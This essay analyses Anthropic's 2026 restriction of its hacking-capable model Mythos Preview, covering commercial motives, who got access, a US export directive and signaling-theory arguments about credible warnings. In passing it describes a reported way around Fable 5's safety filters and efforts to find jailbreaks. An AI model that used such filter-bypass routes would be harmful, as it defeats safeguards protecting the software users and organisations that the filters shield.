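Criminal use of such models is hard to observe. A company can search its own logs for misuse, but nobody can do that when an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on their own computer, and it is rarely possible to tell from a finished exploit which tool produced it.

Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, wrote in a November thread, which Menon reposted, that powerful AI attack tools had reached "every third tier nation state, cybercriminal and digital arsonist". She named one such tool, ARTEX, but cited no cases and did not say how many attacks had occurred. She may be right, but her thread is not evidence of how often criminals use models comparable to Mythos Preview.

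Perlroth also wrote that the "mean time to exploit" had fallen to minus seven days. This usually refers to the average time between a fix and the first attack on the flaw, so a negative number means that attackers struck before the fix on average. The average can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is minus seven days.

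The number of known flaws has risen. VulnCheck counted 93,450 published in 2026 by 9 November. *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) gives a figure of 5,461 for the week of 12 October, the busiest since 2020.

More known flaws can help attackers even if the share they exploit stays the same. If they always exploit 1%, a rise in known flaws from 50,000 to 100,000 would double the number they exploit, from 500 to 1,000. Attacks and victims wouldn't necessarily double, because attackers can use one flaw for a single break-in or for thousands. A higher total can also reflect more discoveries by defenders, which Anthropic wanted.

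VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the evidence didn't support the "danger narrative". But defenders found these flaws first and told the developers privately, so the low rate of exploitation could mean that the head start worked and developers fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them. It could also mean that the flaws were never much use to attackers. Running GLM-5.3 on the unpatched versions would help to distinguish these explanations by showing how many of the flaws an attacker could have found and exploited.

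A quiet year would be weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's warning was exaggerated or that the danger was real and the head start helped. They expect a quiet year with 80% probability in the first case and 60% in the second. A quiet year should then raise their confidence that the warning was exaggerated from 50% to only 57%. If attackers hid well, the year might also look quiet when it wasn't.

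A surge in attacks would be just as hard to interpret. Attackers might have used GLM-5.3 to find new flaws, or they might have studied the many patches and attacked people who were slow to install them, in which case the repair effort would have contributed to the surge. If attacks doubled, critics could say that the head start had failed, and Anthropic could say that attacks would have tripled without it. Settling that would require knowing how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had sold the model in April.

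## Commercial interest and control over access

Evidence that Anthropic profited from withholding Mythos Preview doesn't show that it invented the danger, because it could have profited while believing its own warning. The commercial explanations are still worth testing, because some of them predict things that the safety explanation does not. For example, if Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it lacked the computers to serve it, we would expect it to drop the restrictions once it had enough.

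### A shortage of computing power

Running a large model for many customers takes a lot of expensive hardware, and in early April Anthropic had little to spare. On 10 April, Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services online. That week, OpenAI sent some investors a memo citing Ben Thompson, who writes the business blog Stratechery. Thompson had suggested that limited computing power may have influenced Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

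OpenAI compared its computing capacity with Anthropic's, measured in electrical power. It put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. For 2027, it expected to have more than ten gigawatts and Anthropic to have seven or eight. OpenAI is a competitor of Anthropic and was using these estimates to defend its own very expensive building program.

Serving one more customer costs most software companies almost nothing. Thompson argued that AI companies are now in a different position, because computing power spent on one customer is unavailable to another, according to AI the News That's Fit to Prompt's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (2026). This affects how much Anthropic gave up by withholding the model. Suppose one of its servers can produce ten million tokens an hour with Opus, which sells for $25 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview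 sold for $125 per million, but the same server would produce fewer of its tokens:

| Computing power per Mythos Preview token, compared with Opus | Mythos Preview tokens an hour | Revenue an hour from Mythos Preview | Revenue an hour from Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4 million | $500 | $250 |
| 5 times | 2 million | $250 | $250 |
| 10 times | 1 million | $125 | $250 |

If Anthropic's servers were full and Mythos Preview needed at least five times as much computing power as Opus, selling it to everyone at that price would have brought in no extra revenue. If Anthropic had spare servers, every sale above the running cost would have added profit. So the worse the shortage was, the less money Anthropic gave up by withholding the model. The company has not published how much more computing power Mythos Preview needs than Opus.

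If Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a shortage, it should have released the model when it became cheaper to run, and something like that happened. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, Nolan reported a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than partners were due to pay for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is a different model, and its price doesn't show what it costs to run. But Anthropic wrote in its leaked drafts that it wanted to make Mythos Preview more efficient before any general release.

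Dario Amodei's comments on the market are also consistent with this. In Emily Chang's Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said Anthropic had planned for its computing power to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it about 80 times over a year. He thought a company with that much demand could still get the computers it needed, though "It might just take a month or two." Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

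A shortage of computing power does not explain how Anthropic divided access in June, though. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which suggests that they cost about the same to run, yet it sold Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The important difference was that Fable 5 had filters against hacking requests. The safety explanation predicts this division, and a company that only lacked computers would have had no reason to make it. Anthropic could also have managed the demand in April with a higher price or a limit on each customer's use.

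Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that suspicion about Anthropic's motive had grown by May, and that the company said its motive was purely safety. That is hard to reconcile with the leaked drafts, in which the company called the model very expensive to serve. Anthropic probably waited in April because of both safety and cost. By June the cost mattered less, but the company was still restricting the version that would help hackers.

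OpenAI's chief revenue officer made a harsher accusation in a memo to employees that CNBC obtained. According to the newsletter Universe of AI, the officer attributed Anthropic's strategy to fear, restriction and a belief that AI should be under the control of "a small group of elites". The officer also accused Anthropic of a "strategic misstep" in not acquiring enough computing power. The second complaint partly undercuts the first, because if Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for lack of computing power, the restriction is weak evidence that it wants elites to control AI.

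### High prices and large customers

Anthropic might also have kept the model scarce so that it could charge more. If so, we would expect it to have kept access narrow and the price high until a competitor had something as good. It charged five times the price of Opus, but much of the early use ran on free credits. The lower price in June counts against this explanation, although OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 by then and Anthropic may have had to compete.

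Enterprise sales are a more plausible motive. Project Glasswing put Anthropic's best model in front of some of the largest technology buyers, many of whom would later pay for it. Chang described Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as among Anthropic's biggest backers, and Ghaffary reported a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of computing power from 2027. So at least five of the eleven outside launch partners already invested in Anthropic, supplied it, or both. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also distributed Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said in April that partners could use it through their cloud services.

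A neutral committee would probably have picked the same five companies, even though the choice looks like favoritism. Microsoft makes Windows, Google makes Chrome and Android, and much of the internet runs on Amazon's servers. Stronger evidence of favoritism would be if Anthropic had turned away makers of equally important software with whom it did no business. Mozilla, which makes a competing browser, got access early, which is some evidence against that. The April announcement did not name the 40-odd other organizations or identify any that were refused access, so outsiders could not check for a pattern.

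Amodei told Chang that enterprises "care a lot about trust" and that he had chosen a business model compatible with the company's values. If he is right, a reputation for caution is commercially valuable. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore have increased sales of Anthropic's other products even as the company lost sales of the model itself. It might be hard, even for Anthropic, to determine which effect was larger.

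### The share listing

Anthropic was already considering a public offering when it announced the model, according to Ghaffary. Nolan reported that it filed confidentially for one just over a week before it released Fable 5. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February. Its valuation was $965 billion in May, when it raised another $65 billion, according to an online summary by mitchens84 of a Bloomberg interview with Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

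The Mythos announcement came in the middle of that rise, which is a reason to suspect that the publicity helped, but revenue growth is enough to explain the rise to $965 billion. Revenue tripled in the first quarter, and if the company's value had tripled with it, $380 billion would have become $1,140 billion. The comparison is rough, because the two periods don't match exactly and investors in February had presumably already counted on some of the growth.

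A company preparing to sell shares wants attention, and Anthropic got an enormous amount of it. It also wants revenue, and withholding its best product would tend to reduce revenue in the months investors were about to examine. The listing therefore explains the loud announcement better than it explains the restriction. It might also explain the timing of Fable 5, since a company that has just filed would like its best model on the market. Daniela Amodei gave a different reason for the filing, calling training models "a very capital-intensive business". According to the summary, a computing deal with xAI costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month.

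### From warning to product

In June, Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview had become a product launch. Nine weeks after saying such a model was too risky to release, the company was selling one at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

The reply is that Anthropic did not reverse its position in June, because release had always been conditional on safeguards, as the company wrote on 7 April. Readers who saw only headlines about a model "too dangerous to release" would have missed that condition.

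Marcus still had a point, because Anthropic set the condition, decided when it had been met, and stood to earn a lot of money by deciding that it had. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is waiting for its filters to work or for its product to be ready.

Some details of the launch do favor the safety explanation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the filters too broad. The company also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the filters, and said this hurt its relations with customers. A company interested only in sales would have avoided both the broad filters and the data requirement. The same statement describes thousands of hours of testing by the US government, AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff,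 none of whom found a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filters across a wide range of requests). These tests are better evidence than the company's confidence, though outsiders again had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the testers found.

### Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin

In October, Amodei gave his fullest account of what the delay had cost, during an argument about a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic supported. A draft had leaked, and according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report, critics thought the bill would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to halt a dangerous model.

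One of those critics, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed company actions that looked to him like an attempt to win a race to superintelligence, including about $500 billion in computing deals, a team designing its own chips and quiet changes to its safety commitments. If OpenAI had done the same, he argued, Anthropic's employees would have called it proof of greed.

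Amodei replied on X two days later. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thanked Calvin, conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the criticism better, and listed nine decisions, including the handling of Mythos, that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking, and added, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

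Outsiders can check the dates fairly well. In its April system card, six months before the argument with Calvin, Anthropic had already dated its staff's first use of the model to 24 February, so it did not make up the date to answer him. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, 105 days after that first use. News reports rounded this up to four months, but three and a half is closer.

Only some of the fifteen weeks were a sacrifice for Anthropic, because every developer needs some weeks to test a new model and prepare it for customers. Six of them passed before Anthropic announced anything, so the nine weeks after 7 April are a safer estimate of the delay the restriction caused. Even that may be too long if Anthropic needed some of the time to cut the cost of running the model.

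Outside evidence also supports the claim of a several-month lead, at least in hacking. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three. But it is less clear how withholding a model could use up a lead, since Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview throughout and OpenAI would have trained its next model anyway. Anthropic did lose time to sell something nobody else could offer. If it was five months ahead and withheld the model for two, it lost 40% of that time. Withholding the model may even have protected the technical lead a little, because competitors could not study its answers or train on them.

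The lost revenue is the hardest part to check because, as 新智元 noted, Amodei gave no figure for it. He did tell Chang that another decision on his list, refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, had cost several hundred million dollars. According to the summary published with that interview, he also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially.

In the same conversation, however, he said that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality" and that its growth had, if anything, sped up. Withholding the model may still have cost the company money by keeping its already fast growth from being even faster, but an outsider can't measure that without knowing how much spare server capacity it had.

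Amodei explained the nine decisions by what he calls a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises the standard for its competitors. He said this works only if the company is at the frontier. This limits how much the company can sacrifice, because it has to release its model before its competitors pull ahead. Anthropic had a lead in April, so its decision is little evidence of what it would do without one. 新智元 similarly ended by asking whether Anthropic could wait again with a stronger model and bigger orders.

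### OpenAI's restricted models

On a podcast on 21 April, Altman mocked Anthropic for choosing its customers, but OpenAI was also restricting access to one of its own models. A week earlier, it had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for defensive security work, and limited it to vetted users. OpenAI described it as "in preparation for increasingly more capable models", according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to April 16, 2026* (2026). Nine days after the podcast, Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to selected defenders.

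OpenAI and Anthropic restricted different things, so Altman's criticism was not simply hypocritical. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with filters and reserved a more permissive version for defenders. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview, including capabilities useful to an accountant or a biologist. A customer whom OpenAI refused the permissive version could still buy most of the model's capabilities.

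In June Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in September OpenAI again relied on filters when it released GPT-6 Astra. The companies ended up using the same method, although in April they had disagreed about whether a filtered version was safe enough to sell. OpenAI's decision to sell one within weeks is a reason to ask whether Anthropic could have done so too, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's model at most kinds of exploit and nobody outside Anthropic knew how good Anthropic's filters were.

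### Who got access

Anthropic chose partners whose software many people use, which helps outsiders too. A small German bank that runs Windows and Linux is safer when Microsoft and the Linux developers repair their code, even if the bank never uses Mythos Preview. But nobody was searching the bank's own payment program for flaws, whereas JPMorganChase, as a partner, could search its own software.

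European banks and regulators quickly noticed the unequal access, and most of those who complained in April had not been able to test the model. Governments also got access at different times. Britain's AISI had it by the first week, while Canada's cybersecurity agency waited until early June.

Open-source maintainers could seek access through the Linux Foundation, which was a launch partner, or apply individually through a program called Claude for Open Source. Daniel Stenberg of curl was offered access but did not receive it.

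The 2 June expansion addressed part of the complaint. The risk of intruders is a good reason to have started with a small group, but it doesn't explain why a private company should choose the members.

Anthropic seems to have seen the problem from the beginning. Its April announcement said that an independent body, with members from business and government, "might be the ideal home" for this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could have published its criteria, heard appeals and chosen partners without considering who might buy Claude later. Defenders couldn't wait for one to be set up in April, but Anthropic was still running the program itself in October.

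When Anthropic chooses who gets access to a model, it also chooses who can check claims about that model. AISI's tests were the best outside evidence about Mythos Preview in April. In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its testing before the release of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had excluded AISI from testing one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The omission shows that the most useful independent check on these models depended on Anthropic's cooperation. It doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, and other evaluators may have taken AISI's place.

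### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government took control of access. Anthropic said it received a directive under export control rules at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

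Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It said it had to do this to ensure it complied with the directive, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish users' nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed on, so partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

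The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company examined a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick.

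Anthropic was now arguing that a danger was too ordinary to justify cutting people off. AISLE and other critics had made a similar argument to the company in April, saying that restricting one model achieves little if others can do the same work. Anthropic's new position did not quite contradict its earlier one, because its April case depended on exploits that other models could not build, while the June demonstration involved finding simple flaws.

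Anthropic also objected to the process, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own decision in April met that standard better than the government's order did, because Anthropic published test results and explained its reasons. But the decision fell short on clarity, because Anthropic never said what level of safety would end the restriction or how an organization could qualify for access. A company declining to sell its own product has less to justify than a government forcing it to stop, but a bank without access would have been in the same position either way.

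The government had lifted the order by 30 June, at most 18 days after issuing it. Organizations that had joined Project Glasswing on 2 June faced losing Mythos 5 ten days later, through no fault of their own and with no say in the decision. Although the interruption was short, foreign partners such as a hospital group in Europe now had to worry about decisions in Washington as well as at Anthropic. The order also weakens the idea that Anthropic alone controlled access, because officials could overrule it within an afternoon.

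### The verification program of October

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced much of this selection with an application process. Its expanded Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. Each tier includes the company's most capable models, such as Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and new ones as Anthropic releases them. Applicants who qualify get filters that block less of their work. Project Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access tier.

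Professionals Anthropic would never have thought to invite in April can now ask for access. The dental booking firm probably has no security team, but it could hire a tester who qualifies. The promise to include new models also matters, because each release need not begin with another private list of partners.

Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and it announced no outside body to review its refusals. It could answer more of the charge by publishing how many people apply from each country and type of organization, how many it accepts, and why it rejects the rest. Those figures would show whether a small foreign bank has the same chance of being accepted as a large American customer.

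Anthropic's refusals also mattered less by October, because a rejected applicant could try OpenAI's program or run GLM-5.3. Anthropic therefore no longer decided who could defend themselves with a model of this kind. In April it came much closer to doing so, and it had no comparable application process then.

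## How a company can make a warning about its own model credible

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was also an advertisement for it. A company that calls its model too good at breaking into software tells customers that the model understands code very well. It might want customers to believe this even if criminals could do little harm with the model.

Economists study this problem using signaling theory. Michael Spence, who developed it in the 1970s, used the example of a job applicant with a degree. An employer can't directly observe the applicant's ability, but the degree is good evidence of it if less able people find it much harder to get one. If everyone could get a degree equally easily, the employer would learn nothing about ability from it. Similarly, a company's warning is good evidence that its model is dangerous only if the company would be much less likely to give that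 warning about a harmless model.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. They expect the company to warn the public 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 60% of the time if it isn't, because warnings attract customers. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and the company would warn about 270 of them. The other 700 would be harmless, and it would warn about 420 of those. Only 270 of the 690 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise this person's belief from 30% to 39%.

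Suppose an independent laboratory tests those 690 models, and its test is positive for 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The test would flag 243 dangerous models and 42 harmless ones, so a positive result should raise the person's belief that a model is dangerous to 85%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers with less counting:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

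The warning multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the test by 9. The table below applies the rule to four kinds of evidence, each alone and starting from 30%. All the percentages are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's warning | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Praise from a partner with free credits | 95% | 70% | 37% |
| A positive independent test | 90% | 10% | 79% |
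| Confirmation by a known skeptic | 60% | 5% | 84% |

Much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview is over the 60% in the first row. Someone who thinks companies say whatever sells might put it at 90%, which makes the warning worthless, while someone who has watched Anthropic turn down money on principle might put it at 20%, and then the warning alone raises their belief to 66%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. An independent test is useful because it can persuade both, including the person who gives the company's word no weight.

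### Outside tests before the announcement

Anthropic let outside groups test the model before 7 April, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results six days later. AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with its own records of earlier models. But most people formed their first opinion in the six days before its report came out. Publishing the announcement and the report on the same day would have helped, though the leak in March may have left too little time.

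A company can also weaken outside testing by choosing which results the public sees. Suppose it sends a harmless model to five laboratories, each with a 10% chance of wrongly finding it dangerous. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If the company publishes only that result, a reader who knows that five laboratories tested the model should raise their belief that it is dangerous from 30% to about 51%, rather than to the 79% that a single test would justify.

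There is no sign that Anthropic did this in April. But its system card quoted some testers without naming them, and in September the company reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing. A company could remove the suspicion by naming its testers in advance and giving each the right to publish whatever they find.

### Rival models and controls

Cheng and colleagues pointed out that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview in April. That justifies not reporting a public benchmark, but it doesn't justify leaving rival models out of Anthropic's own Firefox test. If OpenAI's filters blocked the requests, Anthropic could have asked OpenAI for unfiltered access or given the test to an outside laboratory that had it.

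The April results also lacked controls. Schneier and David Lie compared them to a "highlight reel". Anthropic could have mixed faulty code with repaired code. When Fort tested several small models on repaired code, they mistook it for faulty code. Suppose Anthropic gave its model 50 faulty programs and 50 repaired ones, and the model reported a serious flaw in 45 of the faulty ones. That result would be impressive if the model also reported flaws in only two of the repaired programs, but nearly useless if it reported them in 40.

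Anthropic did better in May with SCONE-bench, a test in which models steal simulated money. Cheng and colleagues published the problems and the software that runs them, so anyone can test a rival model on the same contracts. Outsiders without access to Mythos Preview still had to trust Anthropic's figure for that model. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because later models may learn the answers during training.

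### Access for skeptical researchers

A skeptic's confirmation is strong evidence because the skeptic would be reluctant to give it. The company also takes a risk by asking for it, because a skeptic who tries the model and does not confirm the danger should lower a reader's belief in the warning from 30% to about 15%, using the figures in the table. A company that knows its model is harmless would rather keep skeptics out, so letting them in is some evidence that the company believes its own warning.

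None of the leading critics in April appears to have had early access to Mythos Preview. Daniel Stenberg of curl came closest, but he had to rely on a scan that someone else ran. His unflattering report didn't help Anthropic's publicity, but readers had good reason to believe it, and they would have believed a favorable report for the same reason.

Schneier and Lie asked for academic access, independent audits and a legal duty to publish overall performance figures. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that professors would share the model with their graduate students. The worry is reasonable, since unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. But skeptics can test a model without their own logins. Newport or Marcus could have written the tasks and watched Anthropic's staff run them.

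### Costly action

According to signaling theory, a costly action is convincing when it would cost a dishonest company more than it gained. Suppose that withholding a model loses $500 million in sales, and that the reputation for caution brings in $300 million of other business. If the model is harmless, the company loses $200 million by withholding it. If the model is dangerous, withholding it also avoids $400 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so the company comes out $200 million ahead. Only a company with a dangerous model would choose to withhold it, so the choice gives outsiders some evidence that the model is dangerous.

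But if the company's servers are already full, it might lose only $150 million in sales. It would then gain from withholding even a harmless model, so outsiders couldn't tell from its decision whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic's shortage of computing power therefore affects its credibility as well as its profits. Anthropic could help outsiders by publishing an audited estimate of what the delay cost, but it hasn't.

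The usage credits have a similar weakness. Anthropic could have offered them for a harmless model too, because they let large companies try a product they might later buy. Its cash donations are better evidence, since maintainers can spend the money on repairs whichever model they use. Those donations came to only $4 million in April. In August, after slow repairs had become the program's most obvious problem, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

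### Conditions for release

In April Anthropic set no measurable standard for the safeguards it wanted before a wide release, so when Fable 5 came out in June, nobody could show whether the company had kept its word.

A useful condition would include a number and name someone outside the company to measure it. Anthropic might have promised, for example, to release the model once outside testers had spent 1,000 hours attacking its filters and obtained a working exploit in fewer than one attempt in 200. Critics could have argued in April that one in 200 was too many, and checked the result in June.

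Fixed conditions can stop being suitable when circumstances change. If a Chinese company had released an equally capable model in May, holding Mythos Preview to the original standard might have hurt defenders more than attackers. A company can allow for this by saying, when it sets the conditions, which events would lead it to reconsider them.

Anthropic was more precise about reporting. It promised a public account of Project Glasswing within 90 days and gave detailed results in May, well before the deadline. Keeping such a promise is modest evidence of a company's honesty, but outsiders could check that Anthropic had kept it.

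### Proving that a flaw existed without revealing it

A company that finds a dangerous flaw can't publish the details until developers have repaired it. If it waits until then, skeptics may suspect that it learned of the flaw from somebody else. Security researchers solve this with a practice that the blog Kalzumeus calls "dropping a hash". In the case of the dental booking program, it would work as follows:

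1. A researcher writes a report that identifies the faulty lines and explains how to reproduce the crash.
2. The researcher runs the file through a public hash function, which turns it into a short string of letters and numbers.
3. On 1 May, the researcher posts only the string, in a place where nobody can edit it later.
4. The researcher sends the full report privately to the firm.
5. In August, after the firm has released a patch, the researcher publishes the report.
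6. Anyone who doubts the date can run the published report through the same function. If the result matches the string from 1 May, the researcher had that exact report by then.

The method works because even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. Kalzumeus demonstrates this by removing the period from a one-sentence message. Someone might try to cheat by preparing two reports with the same hash and publishing whichever turned out to be more useful. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts with the version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used in April. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need more than 150 million years.

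Anthropic listed fifteen such hashes in the appendix to its April post. The hashed documents covered attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and flaws in cryptography libraries, among other things. It isn't clear whether Anthropic published all fifteen documents by its own deadline.

A hash doesn't show how serious a flaw is, because any file can be hashed, whatever it contains. Even after a company publishes the hashed file, experts still have to work out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and what an attack would achieve. The hash also can't show whether Mythos Preview found the flaw by itself or with a person's help.

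The hashed files in Anthropic's later ledger of open-source findings are more informative. According to Anthropic, each includes Claude's severity rating for the flaw and any rating from the outside firm that reviewed it. Anthropic therefore can't quietly change a rating after the maintainers disagree with it, which they often have.

The dates in the ledger are less reliable. Anthropic says they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. If an entry is dated March but first appeared in the 26 August update, the hash proves only that Anthropic had the document by August. Posting each hash immediately on a site run by someone else would fix this.

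A company could also publish hashes for a hundred weak reports and later reveal only the ten best. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so readers can count the reports it hasn't revealed. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and a date. The reported flaw may not have existed, or Anthropic may have edited the report, which gives it a new hash and a new entry. In September Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones.

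All of this depends on the company publishing the files when it said it would. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported that ten findings were already past Anthropic's 90-day limit and still secret, with another 168 due within a month. It also reported that the policy contradicted itself. Anthropic aimed in one place to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first, but said elsewhere that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Both rules are reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell when Anthropic has missed a deadline if they don't know which rule applies.

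Sometimes a company doesn't need a hash because it can publish everything immediately. In July Anthropic described attacks on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher. Its researchers had found the attacks with Mythos Preview. No working system was at risk, so Anthropic could publish the details for any cryptographer to check. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack was real, because the designers had every reason to defend their own work. It is not direct evidence for the April warning, which was about breaking into computers.

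Skeptics could also use hashes to test the model. A critic could prepare twenty programs, plant serious flaws in ten of them, and publish a hash of the answer key. Anthropic would run Mythos Preview on all twenty and publish its findings before the critic released the key. The hash would let readers check that the critic had not changed the key, without revealing the answers to Anthropic in advance.

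### Was the publicity a mistake?

Some people who agreed with the restriction thought Anthropic had announced it badly. One of them argued, in an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, that the public has limited patience for warnings. People are more willing to listen after visible accidents, but they lose patience with unwelcome claims, especially when the evidence is thin and the speaker stands to profit. If the public dismissed the Mythos warning as hype, it might also ignore a later warning about something worse.

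This critic wanted Anthropic to test other companies' models, run controls, admit its conflict of interest, and let independent evaluators present most of the evidence. The critic also thought the focus on hacking had obscured a more important point, that general progress might produce other dangerous skills just as unexpectedly, since nobody had trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack.

Others replied that better evidence would not have helped much, because people who want to dismiss a danger will find a reason to. The critic had already conceded that some people would accuse even nonprofit evaluators of working with the companies. A quieter announcement might also have led to more leaks, followed by the same accusations of clever marketing.

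That is probably true of the most determined skeptics, but others, such as Newport and Schneier, had asked for evidence that outsiders could check. The critic had also noticed that even cynical commentators treated AISI's analysis with more respect than Anthropic's.

A second reply was that Anthropic needed to convince only governments and security specialists, who could act on the warning, and not the general public. Anthropic could show them an unpatched exploit in private, which would be far more persuasive than a blog post. However, many of the officials who reacted in April had no access to the model and could only read the same documents as everyone else. Officials also need public support to spend money or pass laws in response to a warning.

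One participant objected to the demand for extraordinary evidence. In other industries, people want a company to report a possible defect before it has conclusive proof, and a company that expects ridicule may keep quiet. This is a good argument for letting companies warn on weak evidence, though it doesn't follow that everyone else should act on such a warning. A company needs little proof to delay its own product, but it should offer more when it asks thousands of banks and hospitals to change their plans.

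### Amodei on public distrust

On 15 August, Dario Amodei responded to a critic named Baker, who had accused him of turning the public against AI with his warnings (Fortune, 2026). Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a serious problem but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought ordinary people had distrusted companies and governments for decades and that cheerful advertising would not change their minds. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote.

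This is a sound application of signaling theory, whether or not Amodei meant it that way. Delivering a cure is more credible than promising one because only a company that has found a cure can deliver it. In security, the nearest equivalent is a serious flaw that the maintainer confirms and repairs. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Amodei also wrote that people should criticize AI companies for failing to deliver the benefits they promised, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". But messaging matters when a company asks people to act before they can see any results, as Anthropic did in April.

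He ended by writing that, for public trust, being honest about risks was "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them. Polls from that month don't settle whether he was right. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a CNBC survey in which more than three in four young Americans didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. If Amodei's warnings were the main cause of the distrust, we might expect a larger gap between him and Zuckerberg. But we can't tell from the survey whether he would have been more popular had he said less.

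The public is also suspicious of AI itself. Fortune (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as more of them used it. Such an audience will not give much weight to a company's word, even if the company is honest.

### GPT-2 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 is a good example of one that could be publicly shown to be wrong. OpenAI released a small version of the model in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November, so people had a few months after each release to look for the misuse OpenAI feared.

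OpenAI had said in February that it wasn't sure its decision was right, but many people remember only that a company called a harmless model dangerous. A reader of Schneier's blog wrote in April that Anthropic's claim was "pure marketing hype", just like the one about GPT-2. In the earlier calculation, if the GPT-2 case convinces someone that AI companies warn about harmless models 80% of the time rather than 60%, a new warning raises their belief from 30% to only about 33%.

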